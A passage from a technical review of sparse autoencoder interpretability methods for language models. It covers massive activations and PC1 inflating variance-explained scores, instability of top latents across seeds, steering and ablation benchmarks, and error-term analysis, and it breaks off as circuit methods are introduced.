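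These massive activations are nearly constant across texts, but the model's predictions depend on them. Setting the four numbers to zero wrecked the predictions, but setting them to their average values changed almost nothing.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that one or two early feedforward blocks write massive activations into the residual stream, and that blocks near the end cancel them by adding the opposite values. In Qwen3-8B, the feedforward block in layer 7 writes them, and those in layers 35 and 36 cancel them. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single coordinate of the early block's input controls whether they appear.

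Massive activations usually occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. An attention head has to distribute a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can attend to, even if none of them is useful. Putting the weight on a token that contributes almost nothing lets the head leave the stream nearly unchanged. Massive activations make such a token easy to find. Each block rescales its input vectors to a standard length, so a few huge coordinates make the others tiny, and all tokens with massive activations look nearly alike.

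Attention sinks can exist without massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7B model that normalised each block's output as well as its input, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but attention sinks were about as common as before.

### From a few numbers to most of the variance

The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which activations vary most. Suppose most tokens have vectors of length 1, but one token in 100 has a vector of length 100 that always points the same way. The variance along that direction is about 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99, while the ordinary tokens contribute about 1 in total. PC1 then accounts for about 99% of the variance because of 1% of the tokens.

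Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a similar result for total squared length. They find that massive activations dominate from roughly 20% to 85% of a model's depth, which includes the middle-to-late layers most SAE studies use.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan measured the consequences for SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, with an expansion factor of 4 and k = 64, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. PC1 accounted for about 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

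PC1 carries little information about what a text means. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes for four text-classification tasks averaged 86.4% accuracy on the full activation and the same with PC1 removed, but only 38.4% on PC1 alone. An SAE meant to find meaningful features therefore has to reconstruct the rest of the activation well.

### How PC1 hides reconstruction error

The squared error splits into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and so does the variance. If PC1 holds a share w of the variance, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

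total FVU = w × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside PC1)

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, because errors there would be so costly. The first term is then close to zero, which leaves

total FVU ≈ (1 − w) × (FVU outside PC1)

Suppose PC1 holds a share w = 0.999 of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, but leaves 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. Total FVU is then 0.001 × 0.33 = 0.00033, so the SAE scores 99.97% variance explained while missing a third of the variance outside PC1.

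The figures for Qwen 2.5 7B are almost the same as in this example. Its SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside PC1. Reconstructing PC1 alone would explain 99.89% of the total variance.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 |
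| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 |

By total FVU, the Qwen SAEs look best and the Gemma SAEs worst. Outside PC1, Gemma's are the best and Qwen's the worst.

Short texts make the problem look larger. Delisle and Tan cut their texts to at most 128 tokens, so about one token in 78 was the first in its text. If only first tokens had massive activations, PC1's share in Llama 3.1 8B would fall to roughly 68% in passages of 1,024 tokens. In their evaluation of a released SAE for Pythia-160M, PC1's share was 88% with 128-token passages and 33% with 2,049-token ones.

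### Why the most important latents often fail to recur

Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the next-token loss rose when they set each one to zero in the reconstruction. They then checked whether the top 50 had counterparts in SAEs trained from other seeds, counting latents as counterparts if their decoder similarity was at least 0.7. In Qwen 2.5 7B, only three of the top 50 latents (6%) recurred, compared with 48% of all latents, though one would expect important latents to recur more often than others.

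A small example shows why. Suppose that PC1 is the direction (1, 0, 0) and a token's activation is (12, 0, 0). Each of these dictionaries reconstructs it exactly:

| Dictionary | Decoder directions of active latents | Values | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 12 | 12 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 10 and 10 | 20 |
| C | (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 10 and 10 | 20 |

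In B and C, the parts outside PC1 cancel. If k is at least 2, all three solutions have zero error, so the random starting weights can determine which one TopK training finds. A latent in B and one in C have a similarity of only 0.36, so they don't match. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many such solutions exist when the activations lie along one direction. They call the partly aligned latents tiles.

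Removing a tile removes part of PC1 and also changes the activation in other directions. Without its first latent, dictionary B gives (6, −8, 0), so later layers receive a strong signal along the second coordinate, where the original activation had none. To test whether this matters in real models, Delisle and Tan subtracted only the part of each top-50 latent's contribution that lay outside PC1. In Qwen, this caused 92% as much damage as removing the whole contribution, compared with 78% in Pythia 6.9B and 71% in Llama 3.1 8B. A large ablation effect can therefore come from how one SAE happened to divide up PC1 rather than from a feature the model uses.

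Tiles make up only about 1% of live latents (38 to 106 per model), so they barely affect the share of the whole dictionary that recurs. They matter because they take up many of the top places in the ranking. Among Qwen's top 300 latents, 62% recur, a higher share than in the whole dictionary.

### Why the four models differ

The table gives the share of latents that recur in another seed. The last two columns show two remedies: excluding latents aligned with PC1 from the ranking, and training the SAE with PC1 removed.

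| Model | All latents | Top 50 | Top 50, aligned latents excluded | Top 50, trained without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 62.4% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

Across all ten models, the recurrence of the top 50 falls steeply as PC1's share of the variance rises. Gemma 2 9B has the smallest share, and ordinary latents fill the top of its ranking. Its share is probably smaller because Gemma 2 normalises the output of each block, the same change that reduced massive activations in the experiment by Sun, Canziani and colleagues.

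Llama 3.1 8B is harder to explain, because PC1 holds about as much of the variance there as in Pythia 6.9B. Delisle and Tan point out that Llama's massive activations occur mainly at the start-of-text token, so its tiles fire almost only there and account for less of the total ablation effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 also loses PC1's dominance without the first position, yet only 5.5% of its top 50 recur.

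The figures also depend on which latents are ranked and how. Llama's 39.5% comes from ranking all live latents, while a separate comparison that ranked only the 1,500 most strongly active ones gave 56%. For Gemma 2 9B, ranking by gradient times activation, a common shortcut that avoids removing latents one by one, lowers the figure from 92% to 16%.

Setting a latent to zero is part of the problem. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced a latent's value with another of its positive values, and only where it fired, the top-50 figure rose to 96.5% for Llama and 52% for Qwen with the same SAEs. They tested only a selection of the latents in these two models.

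### What the remedies fix

Training without PC1 is the most thorough remedy. The researcher subtracts each activation's PC1 component, trains the SAE on the rest, and adds the component back to the reconstruction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this reduced FVU outside PC1 by 34% and made the increase in the model's loss 44% smaller. The ordinary SAE had used about 63 of its 64 active latents for PC1-aligned directions at tokens with massive activations. The gains were small in other models, with FVU outside PC1 falling by 4.9% in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.8% in Gemma 2 9B. Most of the dictionary's instability also remained, since 44% to 68% of all latents recurred after the change.

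Training without PC1 didn't always make the top latents easier to describe. Delisle and Tan had one language model write descriptions of the 100 most important latents and another use the descriptions to predict where each latent fires. The average AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.72 in Qwen 2.5 7B, but it fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama 3.1 8B and fell slightly in Gemma 2 2B. Swapping the two language models gave the same pattern. The drop in Llama may not be a real loss, because latents that fire only at the start of a text are very easy to describe, and training without PC1 removes them from the top of the ranking. Probing accuracy with 20 latents changed by less than one percentage point on average in every model.

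A simpler option for an existing SAE is to exclude from the ranking any latent whose squared cosine similarity to PC1 is at least 0.01, about 40 times the average for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. This excluded only 0.7% to 3.9% of live latents and made the top 50 nearly as repeatable as retraining did. But the reconstruction remains as poor as before, and the filter can discard latents that do recur.

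Adding a small penalty on the latents' values to the TopK loss favours the single aligned latent, because dictionary A in the example has a total value of 12 and the others have 20. On GPT-2, the penalty raised the recurrence of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction. The number of partly aligned latents rose from about 65 to 1,307, but most of them now recurred. In another GPT-2 experiment with different training settings, the same penalty strength left only about 53 latents alive. Delisle and Tan tested the penalty on TopK SAEs for only two models, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, so its strength would need tuning on an 8B model.

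The SAE variant matters for the same reason. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had top-50 figures of 95% to 100% in every model, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had figures of only 33% and 32% on Qwen 2.5 7B.

Leaving out the first position is easy and works well for some models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen 2.5 7B, PC1 still accounts for 99.7%. The result for Llama also depends on the start-of-text token. If the tokenizer doesn't add one, PC1 still accounts for 91% of the variance after the first position is removed.

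Filtering out extremely long vectors during training removes them wherever they occur, but the resulting SAE fails badly on them. On Qwen 2.5 7B, an SAE trained this way had an FVU outside PC1 of over 250 when measured on all tokens. It also did worse than the ordinary SAE on the tokens that remained after filtering, with an FVU of 0.34 against 0.28. In the three smaller models tested, filtering worked about as well on the remaining tokens as training without PC1. An SAE trained with filtering should not be applied to the extreme activations, either in evaluation or when its reconstructions replace the model's activations.

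### What this means for released dictionaries

Delisle and Tan also evaluated released SAEs on Wikipedia text. The table shows one middle-layer SAE from each of four releases. They left out start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens for Llama Scope and the two Gemma Scope releases.

| Release and layer | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16, 32,768 latents | 0.371 | 0.378 |
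| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B, layer 21, 131,072 latents, L0 of 110 | 0.146 | 0.227 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B, layer 13, 16,384 latents, L0 of 61 | 0.124 | 0.274 |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3-8B, layer 18, k = 50, all tokens | 0.225 | 20.8 |
| The same SAE without extremely long vectors | 0.329 | 0.337 |

The Llama Scope score needs almost no correction. Gemma Scope's score is misleading at this layer, but its scores at layers 9 and 35 are nearly the same with and without PC1. The Gemma Scope 2 test used only the 1B model, so the error hidden in the 12B SAEs could be larger or smaller.

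The Qwen team removed extreme vectors before training the Qwen-Scope SAEs, so the SAEs never learned to reconstruct them. On all tokens, the SAE appears to explain 77% of the variance, but outside PC1 its error is more than 20 times the variance. Dropping the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths gives a more sensible 67%. Anyone using these SAEs should apply a similar filter, but the Qwen team didn't publish its cutoff. Delisle and Tan got the same result at this layer with cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length.

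### Are latents that fire often artefacts?

The Gemma Scope 2 team penalised latents that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, but *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) argues that such latents often represent something real.

The main experiment in "Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs" used layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. It removed the space spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect. Dense latents therefore reflect something in the residual stream and aren't just a by-product of training.

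Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's value can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some pairs track the position in a sentence or paragraph. Another pair tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. At layer 25, about a fifth of the dense latents raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a particular letter.

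One pair of latents usually represents most of PC1, whatever the SAE's width or L0. This fits Delisle and Tan's results on the same model, where the SAE had two latents closely aligned with PC1. Latents of this kind recurred in every run. The unstable tiles are a different group and need not be dense. In Llama 3.1 8B, they fire rarely because they are active almost only at the start of a text.

The retraining experiment is stronger evidence for the space that dense latents span than for each individual latent. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE could cover the right space with the wrong directions, because dense latents are so often active together. They explain fewer than half of their dense latents, and most of their analysis covers Gemma 2 2B. A high firing rate is a poor reason to discard a latent, but dense latents still need the same tests of meaning and recurrence as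 any others.

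## Whether changing a latent changes the output as predicted

A latent may have an accurate description and recur in every training run, yet have no effect on the model's output. To test for an effect, researchers change the latent's contribution while the model is running and compare the output with what the description predicts. If a latent represents Chinese text, strengthening it should make Chinese output more likely, and removing it should make the model worse at predicting Chinese text.

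### Removing, replacing and adding

Let h now stand for the activation, as in most papers on this subject, d for the latent's decoder direction (of length 1) and z for the latent's value on the current token. The three standard interventions all move h along d:

- Ablation removes the latent's contribution: h′ = h − z d
- Patching gives the latent the value v that it took on another text: h′ = h + (v − z) d
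- Steering adds an amount α that the researcher chooses: h′ = h + α d

With h = (3, 4), d = (1, 0) and z = 2, ablation gives (1, 4). Patching in a value of 5 gives (6, 4), and steering with α = 10 gives (13, 4).

These formulas leave the error term in place. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) do this by computing the error term, changing the latent, decoding, and adding the error term back. Everything cancels out except the change to the one latent.

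If the SAE's error term isn't added back, the model runs on the SAE's reconstruction, and its output also changes because of everything the reconstruction leaves out. Llama Scope's wider SAE at layer 15 raised the loss by 0.162 with no latents changed. If removing one latent adds 0.01, nearly all of the total increase comes from the reconstruction. Subtracting the 0.162 only partly solves this, because the remaining 0.01 is measured on a degraded model that may react differently from the normal one. Keeping the error term has a smaller drawback, which is that ablation can understate a concept's importance because anything the SAE missed about it stays in the residual stream.

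Some studies use directional ablation, which removes the activation's entire component along d, including any part contributed by other latents or the error term. In the example, this gives (0, 4) instead of (1, 4). Directional ablation therefore tests the direction rather than the latent.

### Zero, or a value from another text

Ablation sets a latent to zero, a value it may never take in practice. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, instead uses the value the latent takes on a second text, chosen to differ from the first in a known way. The model could produce this value itself.

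The choice between zeroing and resampling matters most for latents that fire often. Suppose a latent for position in a paragraph always has a value between 4 and 6. Zeroing it gives later layers an input they never normally receive, while resampling, which borrows a value from another text, changes it by at most 2. For a latent that fires once in 2,600 tokens, a value from a random token would almost always be zero, so the two methods would usually give the same result. Resampling only from the latent's positive values tests whether the strength of the firing matters. The choice of replacement value can also change which latents seem most important, as the previous section showed.

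Zeroing latents is a stricter test than steering of whether a few latents contain the whole concept. Karvonen and colleagues point out that steering a few latents can change behaviour even if the concept is spread over many others. Zeroing removes the concept's influence only if the researcher has found every latent that represents it.

### Latents that detect and latents that drive

A latent that responds to a word in the input does not necessarily make the model write that word. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately. They converted each latent's decoder direction into logits and listed the 20 tokens it most promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activations that fall on tokens in this list.

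For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the latent by ten times the value of the most active latent. They then took the listed token that ranked highest in the model's predictions and computed

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is the increase in this quantity. A token with substantial probability ranks near the top, so the score nearly equals the token's gain in probability.

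A latent for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Weak steering with it had no recognisable effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word were "primary". A latent for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

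Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In both models, latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.1 8B is in this middle range, at 59% of the model's depth, although nobody has shown that Llama follows the same pattern.

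Selecting latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the number of listed tokens in each generated text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Random selections of the same size gave no significant gain. Selecting by score helped even among late layers, so depth alone doesn't explain the gain. But the result is partly circular, because the score and the outcome use the same 20 listed tokens. A latent with an abstract effect, such as making an argument more cautious, could also score low because no short list of words captures that effect.

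### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested without word lists whether steering could bring a described concept into the answer to an ordinary request. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, they steered the chat model at 14 strengths on ten instructions, using five instructions to choose the strength and the other five to test it.

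A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
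| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, learns one direction per concept, which is used both to detect the concept and to steer the model. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it. Even this simple method beat the SAE at all four layers.

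The concepts came from descriptions of the SAE's latents, which may have put the SAE at a disadvantage. If a description is wrong, steering with that latent produces a different concept and scores badly, while the other methods learn from examples that match the description. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain part of the result.

They also tried choosing latents by how well each latent detected the concept in labelled examples. This raised the average detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, but the average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. A latent that detects a concept well may therefore be no better at making the model produce it.

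### How far selection closes the gap

Arad and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with high output scores:

| SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Repeat, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Repeat, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Only part of the reported two- to threefold improvement is due to selection. At layer 31, about three quarters of the increase was present before selection. The paper suggests that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain this. Selection multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

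The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because the filtered SAE score covers only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the published scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 cover all 500. If those concepts are easier to steer towards, the other methods would score higher on them too.

Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They matched Gemma 2 9B latents to tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. They then chose a steering strength between 100 and 575 for each latent. On several forums, SAE steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but stayed below prompting. On the concept score alone, SAE steering closed most of the gap to prompting.

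The selection also required a minimum output score, but dropping this requirement made only a modest difference. The chosen latents steered better than random ones even when both sets kept their old Neuronpedia descriptions. So a good match with human labels can identify latents that affect the output, which is more encouraging than AxBench's attempt to select latents by detection. However, these were well-matched latents for popular topics, so the result is weak evidence about typical latents.

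A single latent may also capture too little of a concept to steer it well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Latents whose directions are similar to a trained probe's tend to steer about equally well, so adding the other latents that represent parts of the same concept can help.

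Prompting still scores much higher on Gemma 2 9B, at about 1.07 against 0.55 for the best filtered SAE result. This gap matters to someone who wants to control a model, but it matters less for validation, because a latent can score lower than a prompt and still have exactly the effect its description predicts.

### Moving Paris without changing its language

A description such as "the country a city is in" also predicts what should stay the same. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a test of this from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. To test a candidate for "continent", they proceed as follows:

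1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the candidate's value.
2. Patch that value in while the model processes "Paris is in the continent of". The answer should change from Europe to Asia.
3. Make the same patch in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French.

As in SAEBench's version of the test, the final score averages the rates of changed and preserved facts, so doing nothing scores about 50%.

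On Llama 2 7B, an SAE with 16,384 latents scored 48.6% on new entities and 46.8% on new prompts, slightly worse than leaving the model unchanged. Huang and colleagues warn that the SAE's reconstruction error makes the intervention less faithful to the model, so part of the failure may come from omitting the error term. The best method, which trained directions to change the target fact while leaving other facts alone, scored 60.1% and 65.6%.

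Mueller and colleagues ran the city questions on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. They used the same training procedure to select SAE latents and plain coordinates of the activation, so the comparison depends mainly on the units. These are the accuracies at the best layer, where doing nothing should again score about 50%:

| Units changed | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned for the task | 83% | 64% | 70% |
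| Plain coordinates | 80% | 59% | 64% |
| SAE latents | 72% | 57% | 57% |
| Whole activation | 62% | 53% | 57% |

The SAE latents did worse than the coordinates SAEs are supposed to improve on. The selected groups of latents don't separate these facts well, though some latents may still affect them. Some of the difficulty may lie in the model itself, because Huang and colleagues found country and language hard to separate with every supervised method they tried.

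### Suppressing a Chinese latent

*Qwen-Scope* gives the clearest practical example in this size range. A Qwen3 model began answering an English prompt in English but switched to Chinese partway through. The team ranked latents by how strongly they activated on the response and found one for Chinese text, number 6159, near the top. When they suppressed this latent and regenerated the response, the model answered entirely in English.

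If a response no longer switches into Chinese after a latent is changed, that one case is weak evidence that the change prevented the switch. After ordinary fine-tuning on the larger of two datasets, Qwen3-8B switched into Chinese in only 0.96% of the responses tested, so a response that switched once might not do so again even without the intervention.

A broader experiment in the same work is more convincing. In five models, the Chinese latent's value before thresholding rose over the tokens before a switch to Chinese and peaked at the switch. The researchers then subtracted the latent's direction d, scaled by λ, from the activation at the token before the first Chinese one. Larger values of λ prevented more switches, while subtracting an English latent's direction had a negligible effect.

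This shows that the direction affects whether the next token is Chinese. But the team intervened at the final layer, where little computation remains before the logits. At that layer, subtracting a direction that raises the logits of Chinese tokens would reduce switches to Chinese regardless of what caused them.

English may also be an unusually easy comparison. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) looked for language latents in Llama 3.1 8B by keeping those that fired on all of 100 sentences in a language and discarding those that also fired on random tokens. Typically fewer than five remained. Directionally ablating the top two at each layer raised the loss substantially only on text in the matching language, especially in later layers. The exception was English, where ablation had almost no effect at most layers. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model mixes English with general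 concepts. If Qwen does the same, changing an English latent would have little effect on anything, and Korean or Russian would be a better control.

### The controls that would complete the test

The most important missing test for latent 6159 is a comparison with random directions. The researcher would add random vectors of the same length at the same positions and count how often the switch disappears. With 20 random directions, the latent would have a one in 21 chance of ranking first if it were no different from them. Directions from other latents active at the same token would be a stricter test, since models may react more to those than to random vectors. In Noël's experiment, described earlier, the effects of trained and untrained latents differed only about twofold.

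The *Qwen-Scope* experiment tests a range of steering strengths, which helps distinguish a specific effect from general damage. Wu and colleagues found that, with every method, stronger steering made answers follow instructions less well. A convincing latent should have its predicted effect at strengths within its natural range, before the rest of the answer deteriorates.

Effects on unrelated text should be measured separately. For the Chinese latent, this means testing English prose, code and Chinese that the user asked for, which suppression could easily harm. The Qwen team measured side effects for a related method that penalises language latents during fine-tuning. With the smaller dataset, it cut switching into Chinese in Qwen3-8B from 0.83% to 0.62%. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy fell by 2.1 points on MMLU and 2.9 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but rose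 by 2.4 on a coding test. These figures are for a retrained model, so they don't show what suppressing the latent would do in the original one.

A second SAE trained from a different seed would show whether the effect belongs to the model or to one dictionary. If it belongs to the model, the matching latent in the second SAE should also stop the switches. This needs to be tested, because Li's experiments on image models showed that a similar direction doesn't guarantee a similar effect. *Qwen-Scope* has no second seed with the same settings, but its SAEs with k = 50 and k = 100 at each layer would allow a partial check.

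Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, found 1,211 latents in Llama 3.1 8B whose activity rose with how story-like a text was. They removed all of them and measured the loss on 394 other texts that people had rated. The increase in loss correlated with the ratings at 0.84, compared with an average of 0.04 for ten random sets of latents of the same size. Removing the story latents also harmed story completion more than removing random ones did, but did not comparably harm performance on elementary science questions.

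The random sets had the same number of latents but weren't matched for how often or how strongly those latents fired, so removing them may have taken away much less of the activation. The result also applies to the 1,211 latents as a group, so any one of them might have no effect.

### What a successful intervention proves

A well-controlled intervention shows that moving the activation along a direction changes the output, but not that the latent's description is right. The Qwen team found latents whose activity grew as Qwen3-8B got stuck in endless repetition. Suppressing them reduced the repetition, and strengthening them caused it in normal responses. But the same latents also fired when the model repeated a question on request or copied out the options of a multiple-choice question. They seem to represent repetition in general, which an experiment on endless repetition alone would not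 have revealed.

A successful intervention also does not prove that the model normally uses the direction. Suppose that a later layer computes its score for Chinese as a + 3b, where a and b are two coordinates of the activation. In ordinary text, a is 2 for Chinese and 0 otherwise, while b is always 0. Training would not have corrected the weight on b, because b never varied. Steering by 1 along a raises the Chinese score by 1, but steering by 1 along b raises it by 3, so b looks like the better "Chinese latent" even though the model never uses it.

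Ablating a latent that points along b would have no effect on ordinary text, because there is nothing to remove, so ablation would reveal the problem. Ablation can still give a misleading result for a latent that points halfway between the two coordinates. On Chinese text, where the activation is (2, 0), this latent contributes (1, 1) and the error term is the remaining (1, −1). Removing the latent leaves only the error term and lowers the Chinese score from 2 to −2, twice the drop from removing a itself. The latent would pass both steering and ablation tests, even though half of its contribution lies along a coordinate the model never uses.

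## Whether the dictionary follows the model's own computation

The latent halfway between two coordinates passes steering and ablation tests, although the model never computes with it. Showing that latents have effects therefore does not show that they are the units of the model's computation. For a dictionary's latents to be those units, earlier layers must produce what each latent stands for, and later layers must read it as a separate quantity.

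The earlier dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, fails this requirement if one later block uses only the colour and another only the shape. Removing the "blue square" latent removes both properties from the model's answers, as expected from its description. But three of the dictionary's latents each contain the model's single direction for blue. Ordinary training doesn't correct this, because its loss doesn't depend on the later blocks' weights.

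*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) tested SAEs on small models trained on formal languages, whose strings follow explicit rules. Some latents matched meaningful properties of the strings, but changing those latents didn't have the intended effects. A training objective that exploited the known structure of the data did produce latents with predictable effects, but ordinary text has no such known structure.

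### What the error term contains

The model also computes with whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked how much of this error a linear function of the activation can predict.

An SAE that lacks a latent for a feature leaves a different kind of error from one whose latent misses the feature when it is weak. Suppose three features have perpendicular directions and the SAE has latents for only the first two. The activation (2, 1, 3) then leaves the error (0, 0, 3). The error is always the third coordinate, so a linear function of the activation can predict it. Now suppose the SAE has a third latent that fires only when the feature's strength is above 0.5. Strengths of 0 and 3 leave no error, but a strength of 0.3 leaves an error of 0.3, and no linear function fits all three cases.

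Engels, Smith and Tegmark fitted the formula on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others, using SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the predictable part of the error was smaller in wider dictionaries with the same L0, but the unpredictable part stayed about the same size. If that trend continues, width alone will never remove the unpredictable part, though at some other layers that part did shrink a little.

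The team suspects that the unpredictable part contains fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn. Training a new SAE on each part gave only modest support for this. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and the descriptions of its latents were about five percentage points less accurate. A slower method of choosing the active latents hardly reduced the unpredictable part, so a poor encoder is probably not its main cause.

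Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. The error that SAEs seem unable to learn therefore affects the model's predictions.

Engels and colleagues also discuss a 2024 finding by Wes Gurnee, who compared SAE reconstructions with random vectors at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions raised the model's loss more, which suggested that SAEs systematically lose something the model uses. Two follow-up studies on GPT-2 instead compared reconstructions with activations moved along the difference between two real activations, and the reconstructions no longer raised the loss more. A random direction lies mostly in dimensions where activations hardly vary, so the model may be insensitive to it. SAE errors do raise the loss, but Gurnee's comparison no longer shows that they raise it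 unusually much for their size.

### Training on the model's output

One remedy is to train the SAE on what the model does with the reconstruction. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the reconstruction error in the loss with the KL divergence

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the probability that the original model gives each possible next token and q is the probability after the reconstruction replaces the activation. An L1 penalty still enforces sparsity, and the language model's weights stay fixed.

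An SAE trained on this objective can match the model's output using a coordinate that the model never uses. In the earlier example, the model's score for Chinese was a + 3b, and Chinese text had the activation (2, 0). A reconstruction of (0, 0.67) gives the same score of 2, but the L1 penalty is smaller because the latent needs a value of only 0.67.

Braun and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2 small. Their output-trained SAEs reproduced the predictions well, but the activations in later layers were far from the original ones, and different seeds gave quite different latents. A third version also penalised differences from the original activations at every later layer. It largely fixed both problems. The table compares SAEs on the residual stream before layer 6, chosen to have similar effects on the loss:

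| Training objective | L0 | Live latents | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needs about twice as many active latents to get a similar result, so many of its latents must describe parts of the activation that matter little for the next token. Descriptions of the third version's latents scored at least as well as descriptions of the ordinary SAE's latents. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

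Most of the benefit is available for less. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs normally and used the combined loss

½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

only for the last 25 million tokens, resetting α on every batch so that the two terms counted equally. On Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, this removed 20% to 50% of the increase in loss that the SAE caused. It matched or beat full output-based training at most values of k, though not at k = 20.

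A lower loss doesn't establish that the latents are closer to the model's own units. Karvonen found that a rank-2 change to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the gain, which suggests a simple, shared error rather than thousands of wrong latents. SAEBench scores were mixed. Excluding the two measures that Chanin later found unreliable, ReLU SAEs improved at probing and at editing single facts, while TopK SAEs became slightly worse at editing. SAEs trained on the output from the start had more feature absorption than ordinary ones despite a similar loss. Part of that difference may come from training on neighbouring tokens, since this method can't shuffle activations.

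### Joining latents into circuits

A claim about computation needs an account of how latents at one layer lead to latents at the next and finally to the output. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, build such accounts as graphs whose nodes are latents. In outline, the method works as follows:

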